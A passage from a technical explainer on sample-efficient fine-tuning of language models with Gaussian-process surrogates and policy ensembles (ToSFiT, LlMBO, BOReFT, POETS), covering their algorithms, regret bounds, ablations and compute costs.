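1. The program samples 16 outputs from the pretrained model and scores them. It fits the Gaussian process's mean and scale to these scores, then multiplies the scale by four.
2. It computes the process's predictions from all the scores so far.
3. The model writes 16 new outputs. For each one, the program computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the features and takes $\ln\pi$ from the model.
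4. It updates the weights to increase the objective.
5. It sends one of the 16 outputs for scoring, or several if the laboratory can test them in parallel, and refits the process.
6. It returns to step 2 until the evaluation budget runs out, then reports the output with the highest observed score.

The factor of four in step 1 multiplies every $\sigma$ and leaves the predicted scores unchanged. It guards against overconfidence, because a scale fitted to a few scores can be too small. Menet and colleagues chose the factor by trying five values on a toy task.

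The update in step 4 is a policy-gradient step with one correction. Making an output more likely reduces its own bonus, so the reward in the gradient is slightly lower than the value in the objective:

$$\mu(y) + \sigma(y)\left(\sqrt{-2\ln\pi(y)} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{-2\ln\pi(y)}}\right).$$

This gives 1.35 for A and 0.975 for B. The program turns these rewards into advantages as GRPO does, so ToSFiT resembles GRPO with an optimistic estimate in place of the real score. The real scores affect the language model only through the Gaussian process.

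ToSFiT needs fewer evaluations than GRPO because it can score one rollout in a group of 16 and train on all 16, whereas GRPO must score every rollout first. With a budget of 500 evaluations after the initial 16, ToSFiT can make 500 updates from 8,000 outputs, compared with 31 updates for GRPO. However, the unscored outputs are only as informative as the surrogate, and ToSFiT must still compute features for each one, which for a quantum circuit means simulating or running it.

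The extra computation is small. On the protein task, a step took 1.29 seconds on an A100 processor. Generating the 16 sequences took 1.08 seconds of that, and updating the Gaussian process took 0.0003 seconds. ToSFiT trains all the weights with plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, because Adam relies on running averages of past gradients, which go out of date as each new score changes the objective.

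### What the regret bound guarantees

*Regret* is the gap between the best possible score and the score of the output tested, added up over all evaluations. If regret grows more slowly than the number of evaluations $T$, the average gap shrinks towards zero. The best output found scores at least as high as the average, so its gap also shrinks towards zero.

O'Donoghue and Lattimore proved that regret under their method grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$, where $A$ is the number of options. This is useful for ten options, but with $10^{130}$ possible proteins it guarantees nothing in any realistic number of trials. Menet and colleagues proved a bound that replaces the number of options with a measure of how much there is to learn:

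$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{C\,H\,T\,\gamma_T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{V}(\tilde\pi_t) - \mathcal{V}(\pi_t)\big].$$

The *information gain* $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ evaluations could reveal about the score. With a linear kernel, it grows only as $d \log T$ for $d$ features, because learning the feature weights is enough to predict every string's score. $H$ is the average entropy of the policy, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the noise.

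The second term measures how far the actual language model, $\pi_t$, falls short of $\tilde\pi_t$, the policy that would maximise the objective given the evaluations so far. If the shortfall is the same at every step, this sum grows in proportion to $T$ and the average gap does not shrink to zero.

The bound assumes that the true score is a random draw from the Gaussian process, that the kernel is correct, and that the noise is normally distributed. A real score is one fixed function, and nobody knows the correct kernel. The assumption matters because, as O'Donoghue and Lattimore warn, even small errors in the samples can make the regret of Thompson sampling grow in proportion to $T$.

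The bound is also very loose at practical budgets. The FAQ task has 257 features, including a constant. With noise at 1% of the scale and a policy entropy of 100 (100 tokens at 1 each), the first term alone allows an average gap of about ten prior standard deviations after 500 evaluations, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. This gap falls below one standard deviation only after about 84,000 evaluations. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what the regret depends on than for predicting how well a run of 500 evaluations will do.

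Menet and colleagues draw two recommendations from the lag term. The first is to start from a pretrained model with an informative prompt, so that the policy begins near good outputs. Gradient training learns only from the outputs the model samples, and a model that wrote random characters would almost never sample a valid program. The second is to make small updates, so that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

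The theorem alone does not justify small updates, because its lag term favours fitting the objective as closely as possible at every step, which could mean large updates. Early in a run, such close fitting would be harmful. Before any evaluations, the Gaussian process gives every string the same prediction and uncertainty, so the objective is highest for a policy that generates all strings with equal probability, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model that changes slowly stays close to valid outputs while the surrogate learns which regions are poor, so some of the lag penalised in the theorem is useful in practice. When Menet and colleagues later ran ToSFiT for *POETS*, they also added a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point more directly.

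### The ablations

An *ablation* changes or removes one part of a method to measure its effect. In one ablation, Menet and colleagues tested the value of the starting point by removing the number of qubits from the prompt on the quantum task. The best scores were significantly lower for the rest of the run, even though the surrogate, the features and the training were unchanged. Writing a sensible prompt requires no evaluations, so it is worth doing first.

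A high learning rate helped at first on the FAQ task and then stalled the search, which fits the argument about small updates. Taking several gradient steps between evaluations improved the results per evaluation on the protein task. Each extra step generates 16 fresh outputs and trains on them with the same surrogate, so it reduces the lag without using more evaluations. ToSFiT takes one step per evaluation by default, which makes sense when scoring is fast. If an assay takes a day, 100 steps at 1.29 seconds each add only about two minutes. However, the learning-rate and multi-step results come from different tasks, and enough small steps could presumably also erase the model's prior knowledge.

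The "actor critic" baseline has no uncertainty bonus and maximises only the predicted score. Its outputs tended to lose diversity, and its best scores were lower than ToSFiT's. A constant reward for entropy preserved more diversity, but it cannot distinguish unexplored outputs from ones already known to be poor. ToSFiT's bonus falls as $\sigma$ falls, so the policy can concentrate on outputs with high predicted scores once the surrogate has enough data.

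On the protein task, testing more outputs per round, up to 16, took slightly more evaluations to reach a given score but far fewer rounds. This suits a laboratory that runs samples in parallel. Varying the number of outputs generated per step between 4 and 64 made little difference.

### Does a Gaussian process count as a reward model?

ToSFiT needs a model of the score, but not one trained on human preferences before the search begins. In this sense, the method is "free of reward models".

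Menet and colleagues use the term "reward model" more broadly. They already call the Gaussian process a reward model in their original description of the algorithm, and their comparison in *POETS* lists ToSFiT as relying on an external one. This usage is also reasonable, because the language model trains on the process's estimates and never directly on the real scores. Like any policy trained on estimates, it can learn to write outputs whose estimated scores are too high.

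A reward model that stays frozen during training keeps overrating the same outputs, whereas ToSFiT can correct such errors because it sends some of its favoured outputs for real scoring. A low score reduces the estimate for those outputs and for any others with similar features. This works only if good and bad outputs have different features. If two texts have identical features, the Gaussian process gives them the same estimate, even if their real scores are very different and however many evaluations are run.

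ToSFiT's usefulness therefore depends on whether good features exist. For a new kind of protein assay, they might come from a pretrained protein model, and a user can test them on any past measurements before starting. If a Gaussian process fitted to half of those measurements predicts the other half no better than their average would, the features give ToSFiT little useful information.

*Generative Bayesian Optimization* (2025) trains a generative model directly on the observed scores, without fitting a separate surrogate, so that the model generates outputs with probability proportional to an acquisition function. For example, it can learn to generate outputs like those that scored above a threshold. The model learns only from scored outputs, whereas ToSFiT can also learn from unscored ones.

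### Gaussian processes that imitate another model

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Gaussian process to guide fine-tuning, but its black box is a large language model that users can query without access to its weights. The method aims to make that model more accurate on a task that already has a dataset of correct answers. It has no score to maximise and doesn't search for new outputs.

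Proxy tuning adjusts a large model's outputs using a small *proxy* model whose weights are open. When answering a question, the system takes the large model's logits (the raw numbers behind its token probabilities) and adds the tuned proxy's logits minus the untuned proxy's. The original version trains the proxy on its own, which needs no queries to the large model but often brings only a limited improvement. A later version includes the large model's logits in the training, so it has to query the large model throughout. Xie and colleagues query it on about 1% of the examples, chosen to be varied, and fit a Gaussian process that predicts its logits for the rest. Where the predicted variance is too high, the program queries the large model instead.

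Average accuracy rose from 55.92% for the pretrained models to 86.85%, using 1.38% of the queries that the later version needs. These queries are not evaluations of a black-box score, so the saving can't be compared with ToSFiT's. The Gaussian process in proxy tuning also predicts what another model would output, whereas the one in ToSFiT predicts how good an output is. Proxy tuning needs correct answers to train on, so it wouldn't help someone who has only a protein assay.

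## Bayesian optimisation over steering codes and very small adapters

ToSFiT fits its Gaussian process to features of texts, so it works only when those features predict the score. Another approach is to give the language model a few continuous controls and fit the Gaussian process to their settings. A setting might be four numbers that change the model's weights, or 64 numbers that change one of its internal activations. The program chooses a setting, the model writes an output under it, and the program assigns the output's score to that setting. Maximising the acquisition function over a box of real numbers is much easier than maximising it over strings.

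The controls have to be few enough for a Gaussian process to learn how they affect the score from a few hundred trials, yet strong enough to improve the model's output. LlMBO uses very few random directions in the weights. BOReFT learns its controls from example outputs before the search starts.

### Adapters with a handful of numbers

Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model has about 2.5 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W \approx U\Sigma V^\top$, and keeps only the $r$ directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The adapted matrix is

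$$W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix of size $r$ by $r$, and training changes only the coefficients $v_1, \dots, v_u$. If all layers share the same coefficients, the whole network has only $u$ trainable parameters. Setting them all to zero restores the original model.

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train an adapter with 13 parameters, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with an adapter of the same size. They attribute the gap to the fact that supervised training has to fit every detail of the example text, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer.

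Some of these gains probably reflect ability that the model already had but the test conditions had hidden. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the same model's score from 64.6% to 74.6%. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a different prompt and grader and measured 75.4% for that model with no additional training.

### How LlMBO searches

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni et al.) replaces GRPO with Bayesian optimisation for very small adapters. Its method, LlMBO (Large language Model Bayesian Optimization), is designed for one to eight coefficients.

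1. The program scores the unchanged model eight times, along with eight other settings spread evenly over the search box.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the results.
3. It draws a random function from the process, evaluates that function at 2,000 or more settings inside a trust region, and picks the setting where it is highest. This is Thompson sampling.
4. It loads the corresponding adapter and has the model answer 256 randomly chosen training problems, once each. The share of correct answers is the setting's *pass rate*.
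5. It adjusts the size of the trust region and returns to step 2, for about 400 rounds.
6. It returns the tested setting with the highest predicted score, since the highest observed score may owe too much to luck.

The *trust region* is a smaller box around the best setting so far. Its side starts at 0.8 of the search box's side. A trial succeeds if its predicted score beats those of all earlier settings. The side doubles after three successes in a row and, with up to four coefficients, halves after four failures in a row. From the starting size, 28 straight failures halve the side seven times, to about 0.006, and the search then restarts elsewhere.

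Kulkarni and colleagues set the limits of the search box by calculating how far GRPO could move each coefficient. With four coefficients, GRPO runs for about 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.00025, so each coefficient can range from −0.1 to 0.1.

### Turning a pass rate into an observation

Gaussian process regression assumes normally distributed noise, but a pass rate is a fraction of successes and must lie between 0 and 1. The usual estimate of its noise variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, is also unreliable when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. If a model solves 16 out of 16 problems, the estimated variance is zero, and the regression would treat that result as exact.

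LlMBO starts from a uniform prior on the true pass rate. After $s$ correct answers out of $n$, the rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The program converts the rate $p$ to its *logit*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, and gives the process the logit's mean and variance:

$$\hat\mu = \psi(1+s) - \psi(1+n-s), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \psi_1(1+s) + \psi_1(1+n-s).$$

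The digamma function $\psi$ and the trigamma function $\psi_1$ reduce to simple sums for whole numbers. With 12 of 16 problems solved,

$$\hat\mu = \psi(13) - \psi(5) = \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 1.02,$$

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \psi_1(13) + \psi_1(5) \approx 0.080 + 0.221 = 0.301.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.301} \approx 0.55$. One standard error either side of the estimate corresponds to pass rates of about 62% to 83%. A score of 16 out of 16 gives a logit of 3.38 with a standard error of 1.31, so the process treats it as a high but uncertain result. With 192 of 256 solved, the pass rate is again 75%, but the standard error falls to 0.14.

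Sampling one answer per problem gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate than sampling several answers to fewer problems, because repeated answers to one problem tend to agree. On Qwen2.5-7B, four answers to the same problem gave as much information about the pass rate as two answers to different problems. GRPO can't do this because it needs several answers per problem to compute its advantages.

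Kulkarni and colleagues also tried splitting the 256 answers in each round among four settings, which did no better for the same number of answers. With 64 problems per setting, the final choice's observed pass rate was 3.7 points above its accuracy on the full training set, compared with 0.4 points with 256 problems per setting.

### The comparison with GRPO

The comparison of LlMBO and GRPO covers 2,098 training runs on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each random seed, both methods searched the same adapter directions. Both generated 256 answers per round for the same number of rounds, but LlMBO's restarts raised its median total to 123,000 answers, compared with 101,000 for GRPO.

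LlMBO still used only about 30% of GRPO's training computation, because it uses the model only to generate answers. GRPO also has to recompute the answers' probabilities and run a forward and backward pass for the gradient. On a 24 GB graphics card, LlMBO could run with all four of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter architectures, while GRPO could train only one.

The table shows percentage points gained on MATH-500, with answers sampled at temperature 1. Results for up to four coefficients are means over eight seeds, and the others are means over three.

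| Coefficients | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B: LlMBO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: LlMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| 16 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 64 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| 256 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 13.5 |

LlMBO's lead is clearest on these two models with two or four coefficients. On the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek, the two methods performed similarly because neither improved accuracy much. GRPO with four coefficients or fewer changed their accuracy by at most 1.9 points. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter raised greedy GSM8K accuracy by about 19 points on both Llama and Mistral, so those models could improve, but apparently not along TinyLoRA's random directions.

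With 64 and 256 coefficients, LlMBO fell behind on average and its results varied a lot between seeds. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the evaluation budget fixed, and a few hundred trials cover very little of a 256-dimensional box.

If there is enough memory for GRPO, enlarging the adapter would usually help more than changing the optimiser. On Qwen2.5-7B, LlMBO's best result in the table is a gain of 15.8 points, compared with 28.5 for GRPO with a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

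The gains at temperature 1 also look less impressive when compared with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.5% at temperature 1 and 64.0% with greedy decoding. Tuning four coefficients with LlMBO raised the temperature-1 score to 53.8%, still about 10 points below the untrained model's greedy score.

### Training for greedy decoding

LlMBO can train directly for greedy accuracy, which a policy gradient cannot do. Suppose the model's two most likely next tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9. An adapter change that raises the second by 0.05 leaves the greedy choice the same, but raising it by 0.2 switches the choice and perhaps the final answer. Greedy accuracy is therefore flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain points, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. At temperature 0, GRPO's rollouts for a prompt would also be identical, so their advantages would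 all be zero. LlMBO compares pass rates instead of using this gradient, so it works as long as the settings it compares are far enough apart to change some answers. Evolution strategies can use greedy decoding for the same reason.

With four coefficients, training on greedy accuracy instead of temperature-1 accuracy improved greedy GSM8K results by 3.2 points on average over four base models, though it made no clear difference on Qwen2.5-7B. The largest lead over GRPO was 27.3 points, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two coefficients. Part of this lead came from suppressing a repetition loop that had ruined many of the model's greedy answers.

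Averaged over the four larger model families, LlMBO passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 answers, compared with GRPO's 101,000. This fiftyfold saving is less impressive than it sounds because GRPO had gained only about one point by the end of its runs.

### When there is nothing to gain

LlMBO did slightly worse than GRPO on the Instruct models, which had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four coefficients, the Gaussian process predicted that its chosen setting would raise the training pass rate by 2.3 points, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.0 point. GRPO raised MATH-500 accuracy by 0.2 points.

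Each pass rate had a standard error of almost three points. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two settings would take about 61 evaluations of each, and the whole search had about 497. With no real improvement to find, the search returned a setting that had scored well by chance. GRPO stays near the original model because it starts at zero and noisy gradients mostly cancel out. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that LlMBO retest the final candidates on new problems and keep the original model unless one is clearly better.

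### BOReFT learns its controls first

BOReFT searches over 64 numbers, a size at which LlMBO struggled. It can probably do this because its controls are learned from examples, which makes nearby settings produce related outputs.

The controls act on a *hidden activation*, the vector of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. Agarwal and colleagues change this vector once, after the first layer and at a marker token in the prompt:

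$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, and $R$ and $W$ are small learned matrices (this $W$ is not one of the model's weight matrices). The *code* $b$ contains the 64 numbers that the search controls. The formula replaces the components of $h$ along 64 learned directions with $Wh + b$. With one direction, if $Rh = 3$, $Wh = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the value along that direction changes from 3 to 1.5. The language model stays frozen.

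Training requires example outputs with descriptions. For Semantle, Agarwal and colleagues used 3,072 English words with definitions written by Claude Opus 5. For molecules they used 1,024 SMILES strings with published descriptions, deliberately choosing molecules with low predicted activity. An encoder turns each example into a normal distribution over codes, and the loss has three parts:

- *Reconstruction* trains the steered model to write the example when given its code.
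- The *prior* is a KL penalty that keeps the distributions close to one shared normal distribution, so the codes stay in a compact region.
- *Self-distillation* compares the steered model, which sees only the code, with an unsteered copy that has read the description. It trains the steered model to match the copy's token probabilities, so a code also produces other outputs that fit the description.

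The program then limits the search to a box around the average codes of all the examples. A Gaussian process predicts scores from codes, and the program selects the next code by expected improvement, computed on a log scale. The model writes one output with that code, and scoring the output uses one evaluation.

### What the codes can express and what the search finds

A failed BOReFT run can mean that no code produces a good output or that the search missed the codes that do. Write $f^*$ for the best score any output could have, $F(b)$ for the expected score of outputs written with code $b$, and $F^*$ for the highest expected score in the box. The total shortfall is then

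$$f^* - F(b) = \underbrace{(f^* - F^*)}_{\text{representational gap}} + \underbrace{(F^* - F(b))}_{\text{search gap}}.$$

If the best possible score is 1.0, the best code averages 0.9 and the search returns a code that averages 0.75, the representational gap is 0.1 and the search gap is 0.15. More evaluations can reduce only the search gap. Reducing the representational gap requires better training data or a different code space.

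Agarwal and colleagues prove that reproducing the training examples does not guarantee reaching any new output. They also prove an upper bound on the representational gap, assuming that outputs with similar embeddings have similar scores. The bound is the sum of a *coverage error* and an *interpolation error*. The coverage error is how far the best output's embedding lies from mixtures of the training examples. The interpolation error is how much outputs from mixed codes differ from the meaning expected of the mixture.

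Increasing the training set from one word to 3,072 reduced the median coverage error on unseen words from 0.89 to 0.59, and the search improved too. But the bound is very loose. At an error of 0.59, it guarantees an expected similarity of only 0.41 on Semantle, even with perfect interpolation, whereas BOReFT's best words averaged 0.892 on unseen targets.

### Which parts of BOReFT matter

Agarwal and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the Semantle searches. They used five hidden words from the training set and five unseen ones, with three runs each.

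| Version | Training words found (of 15) | Unseen words found (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6 | 8 |
| No self-distillation | 6 | 3 |
| No reconstruction | 2 | 5 |
| No shared encoder | 1 | 4 |
| No distributions over codes | 0 | 3 |

Without self-distillation, the method found just as many training words but fewer unseen ones. This fits the purpose of self-distillation, which is to make codes produce more than the examples. With so few runs, though, a difference of five words could be chance. The drop from 14 words to 3 when each example has a single code instead of a distribution is much clearer.

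Widening the search box by a tenth of each code's standard deviation at both ends reduced the total from 14 words to 7, and widening it by half a standard deviation reduced the total to zero. In 64 dimensions, lengthening every side by 23% multiplies the volume by more than 400,000, and most of the added space contains codes unlike any seen in training.

The search settings also had large effects. Expected improvement found 14 words, an upper confidence bound found 10, and Thompson sampling found 5. Changing the kernel reduced the total to 8 or 9. All these tests used the same ten hidden words as the main experiment, so the main result is somewhat optimistic if these tests guided the choice of settings.

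### InstructZero, BOPRO and GOLLuM

Searching over a model's continuous inputs predates both methods. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used such a search to find instructions for ChatGPT, whose weights were not accessible. Each candidate was a set of ten numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into a *soft prompt*, a set of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. Given the soft prompt and five examples of the task, an open model, Vicuna, wrote an instruction. The score was ChatGPT's accuracy on 20 validation questions when following that instruction.

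Different soft prompts can produce instructions that work equally well. InstructZero's kernel therefore treats tried prompts as similar when their instructions lead ChatGPT to similar answers, and it estimates the similarity of new prompts from their distance to the tried ones. Chen and colleagues reported that InstructZero had the best accuracy of three methods on all 32 of their tasks. But if the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 20 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues also say they found InstructZero ineffective in practice in their 2025 work. *DRO-InstructZero* is a later variant designed to find instructions that still work when the data change.

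BOPRO, a 2025 method, guides its search with a Gaussian process fitted to the embeddings of past outputs. It builds an OPRO-style prompt from five neighbouring outputs and their scores. BOPRO cannot turn an embedding back into text, so it relies on the language model to write an output whose embedding falls in the intended region.

GOLLuM, the chemistry method from Ranković and Schwaller, trains its embedding model during the search, which moves outputs with similar scores closer together in the feature space and others further apart. Ranković and Schwaller tuned the settings on one dataset and reported consistent improvements across 19 benchmarks. BOReFT uses a small version of this kind of training, passing each code through a trained layer before the kernel compares it with others.

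### What each method demands

| Method | What the process models | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlMBO | One to eight adapter coefficients | Weights, but no gradients | Many problems with automatic checking |
| BOReFT | A 64-number code | Activations, and gradients during preparation | One to three thousand outputs with descriptions |
| InstructZero | A ten-number soft prompt | Input vectors of an open model; text access to the model that does the task | Five examples and 20 validation questions per task |
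| BOPRO | Embeddings of past outputs | Prompts only | A few scored outputs to start from |
| GOLLuM | Trainable features of candidates | Weights and gradients of the feature model | A list of candidates to choose from |

LlMBO suits someone who wants a better policy and can check answers automatically. It needs 256 scored answers for each setting, so a full search would be impossible with a laboratory assay. BOReFT uses one evaluation per setting and returns a single output, so it is better suited to finding one molecule with a few hundred measurements.

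BOPRO and InstructZero need models that can follow instructions or infer a task from examples. LlMBO does not, and could adapt ProtGPT2. BOReFT's self-distillation needs a model that can read a description and write something that fits it, so this part of its training would not work with ProtGPT2.

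## Policy ensembles that carry uncertainty without a reward model

ToSFiT, LlMBO and BOReFT estimate uncertainty with a Gaussian process, so they need either good features of the outputs or a small set of controls. POETS, which Menet and colleagues published in May 2026, needs neither. It trains several policies on randomly reweighted versions of the same scores and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It can do this because a policy trained with a KL penalty also encodes an estimate of how outputs compare in score.

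### The reward a policy implies

Solving the closed form of the KL-penalised objective for the reward, as DPO does, gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The formula also works in reverse. Given any policy $\pi$, it defines an *implied reward*, the reward for which that policy would be optimal.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of output A and halved that of output B. Their implied rewards are $0.1 \ln 2 + c = 0.069 + c$ and $-0.069 + c$. The unknown constant $c = 0.1 \ln Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and the rewards differ by about 0.14.

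The missing constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Adding 5 to every score multiplies each $e^{r/\beta}$ and the normalising constant $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues proved more generally that two rewards have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. An implied reward can therefore rank outputs for the same prompt and measure the gaps between their scores, but it can't give an absolute score.

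### GRPO as a least-squares fit

If a policy implies a reward, one way to train it is to make the implied reward match the observed scores. For a group of $G$ rollouts, write $\ell_i = \log \pi(y_i) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)$ and use bars for group averages. After subtracting the averages to remove the constant, the error on rollout $i$ is

$$e_i = (r_i - \bar r) - \beta(\ell_i - \bar\ell).$$

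The loss is the average squared error, $L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i e_i^2$. Only $\pi$ depends on the weights being trained, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\frac{2\beta}{G}\sum_i e_i\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_i) - \bar g\big) = -\frac{2\beta}{G}\sum_i e_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i),$$

where $\bar g$ is the group average of $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$. It drops out because the errors sum to zero.

A step against this gradient raises or lowers each rollout's log-probability in proportion to the error $e_i$. To compute $e_i$, we subtract the KL penalty $\beta\ell_i$ from the rollout's score, then subtract the group average of that difference. The result is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation, if the KL penalty is counted as part of the score.

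The four rollouts from the GRPO example score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Before training, every $\ell_i$ is zero and the errors are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the errors reach zero when the log-ratios are −3, −1, −1 and 5 relative to their average. At that point, the ratio of the best rollout's probability to the worst's is about 3,000 times its starting value, and these four scores stop changing the policy.

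Before POETS, *REBEL* (2024) also reduced reinforcement learning to a series of least-squares fits to differences in reward, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derived the same kind of gradient from squared errors on pairs of rollouts, without assuming that the current policy generated them. The latter uses the current policy as the reference at each step, so each fit starts again from zero. POETS keeps the reference fixed, which lets the implied reward build up over the run. *Group-Relative REINFORCE* also warns that a group samples only a tiny part of the possible outputs, so these steps can lead to a suboptimal policy if the data are poor.

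Standard GRPO is not quite equivalent to fitting one policy in this way, although Menet and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent. The original GRPO puts its KL estimate in the loss rather than the score. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives a biased gradient for the KL penalty. Of the four combinations the paper examines, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the score gives an unbiased gradient. For a one-token output that has become ten times as likely, the plain log-ratio pushes the probability back down with strength $2.3\beta$, and GRPO's version with only $0.9\beta$. GRPO also divides the scores by a different standard deviation in each group, so the scale of its target keeps changing. POETS includes the KL terms when it computes the baseline, so the derivation describes POETS better than GRPO in general.

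### Training the ensemble

POETS normally trains 16 policies that share almost all of the network, called the *trunk*. Each policy has its own LoRA adapter, or *branch*, on the final layer, which turns the network's activations into token probabilities. Each round has five steps.

1. For each of 16 rollouts, the program picks a policy at random, and that policy writes the whole output.
2. The program scores the outputs.
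3. For each policy separately, it draws a random whole-number weight for every output from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is 0 with probability 37%, 1 with probability 37%, and 2 or more otherwise.
4. It computes each policy's errors and gradient as above, counting each output as many times as its weight.
5. It updates each branch with its own gradient and the trunk with the sum of all the gradients.

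The random weights approximate the *bootstrap*, a standard way to measure uncertainty by refitting a model to resampled copies of the data. Poisson weights can be drawn as each output arrives, whereas ordinary resampling needs the full dataset in advance.

The table shows how two policies could treat the same four rollouts at the start of training. The push is the weight multiplied by the error.

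| Score | Policy 1: weight | Policy 1: push | Policy 2: weight | Policy 2: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Policy 1 moves towards the best output. Policy 2 gives that output no weight, so its average is only 0.3 and it moves towards the outputs that scored 0.4. If the 1.0 came from a promising kind of output, later rollouts of that kind will move policy 2 towards it too. A policy has a 37% chance of giving no weight to any one rollout, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of giving no weight to all of ten similar rollouts. The policies therefore disagree most where there are few rollouts, and more evaluations reduce the disagreement, which makes it a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

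Choosing a policy at random from the ensemble approximates Thompson sampling. Each policy implies one plausible reward function and is already the best policy for that function under the KL penalty, so the program doesn't have to search for the function's best output.

This measure of uncertainty is zero at the start of a run, because the branches begin with $B = 0$ and all the policies are therefore identical. A Gaussian process, by contrast, is most uncertain before it has any data. Reweighting also can't represent uncertainty about kinds of output that none of the policies has generated. The policies can disagree about such outputs only if they generalise differently.

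### What 16 policies cost

Menet and colleagues measured the cost of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with one H200 processor. Times are in seconds per round.

| Policies | Peak memory (GB) | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.0 | 81.4 | 36.6 | 118.0 |
| 8 | 124.9 | 81.1 | 41.1 | 122.2 |
| 16 | 135.5 | 81.0 | 46.1 | 127.1 |

Sixteen policies took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. The overhead is small because the program runs the trunk once for all the policies and only one policy writes each rollout. Training alone took 26% longer, so the total time overhead would be larger in a task with less generation. Eight policies performed about as well as 16 and would roughly halve the extra time and memory.

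### Tests of the mechanism

If disagreement measures uncertainty, the policies' average implied reward should be less accurate where they disagree more. Menet and colleagues checked this on molecules designed for three target proteins, and found correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 between the ensemble's variance and its squared error. A perfectly calibrated ensemble with normally distributed errors could reach at most 0.577, because an uncertain prediction can still be right by chance.

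These correlations are good evidence that the disagreement is informative, but weaker evidence of calibration, because a correlation stays the same if every predicted variance is ten times too small. The ceiling of 0.577 applies only when the predicted variances vary enormously. If the standard deviation of these variances equals their mean, the ceiling is 0.45, so a correlation's distance from 0.577 doesn't measure how far the ensemble is from perfect.

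The molecule runs also used a much larger KL coefficient ($\beta = 0.1$) than some of the other runs, such as those on proteins ($\beta = 0.0001$). At 0.1, a policy can match a score difference of 0.5 by changing the relevant log-ratio by 5. At 0.0001, matching a difference of 1 requires a change of 10,000, which a few hundred updates almost certainly can't produce. The protein policies' implied rewards must therefore be far from the real scores. Disagreement among these policies may still help guide the search, but the calibration result from molecules doesn't apply to them.

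In an ablation, Menet and colleagues moved the weights gradually from Poisson draws to a constant 1. With constant weights, all the policies see the same data and differ only in the random starting values of their $A$ matrices. The full Poisson weights proved important for keeping the policies different. Raising the branches' rank from 16 to 256 also made the policies differ more, and the best runs had ranks of 128 or 256.

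The most practical evidence for the ensemble comes from replay, where POETS can store the last few batches with their weights and train on them again. The table shows the average best-seen score on the protein task, with standard errors over 25 runs.

| Evaluations | Newest batch only | Last four batches |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 70.4 ± 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 ± 4.5 | 80.4 ± 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 78.5 ± 4.9 | 86.0 ± 4.9 |
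| 4,000 | 82.3 ± 4.9 | 92.1 ± 4.8 |

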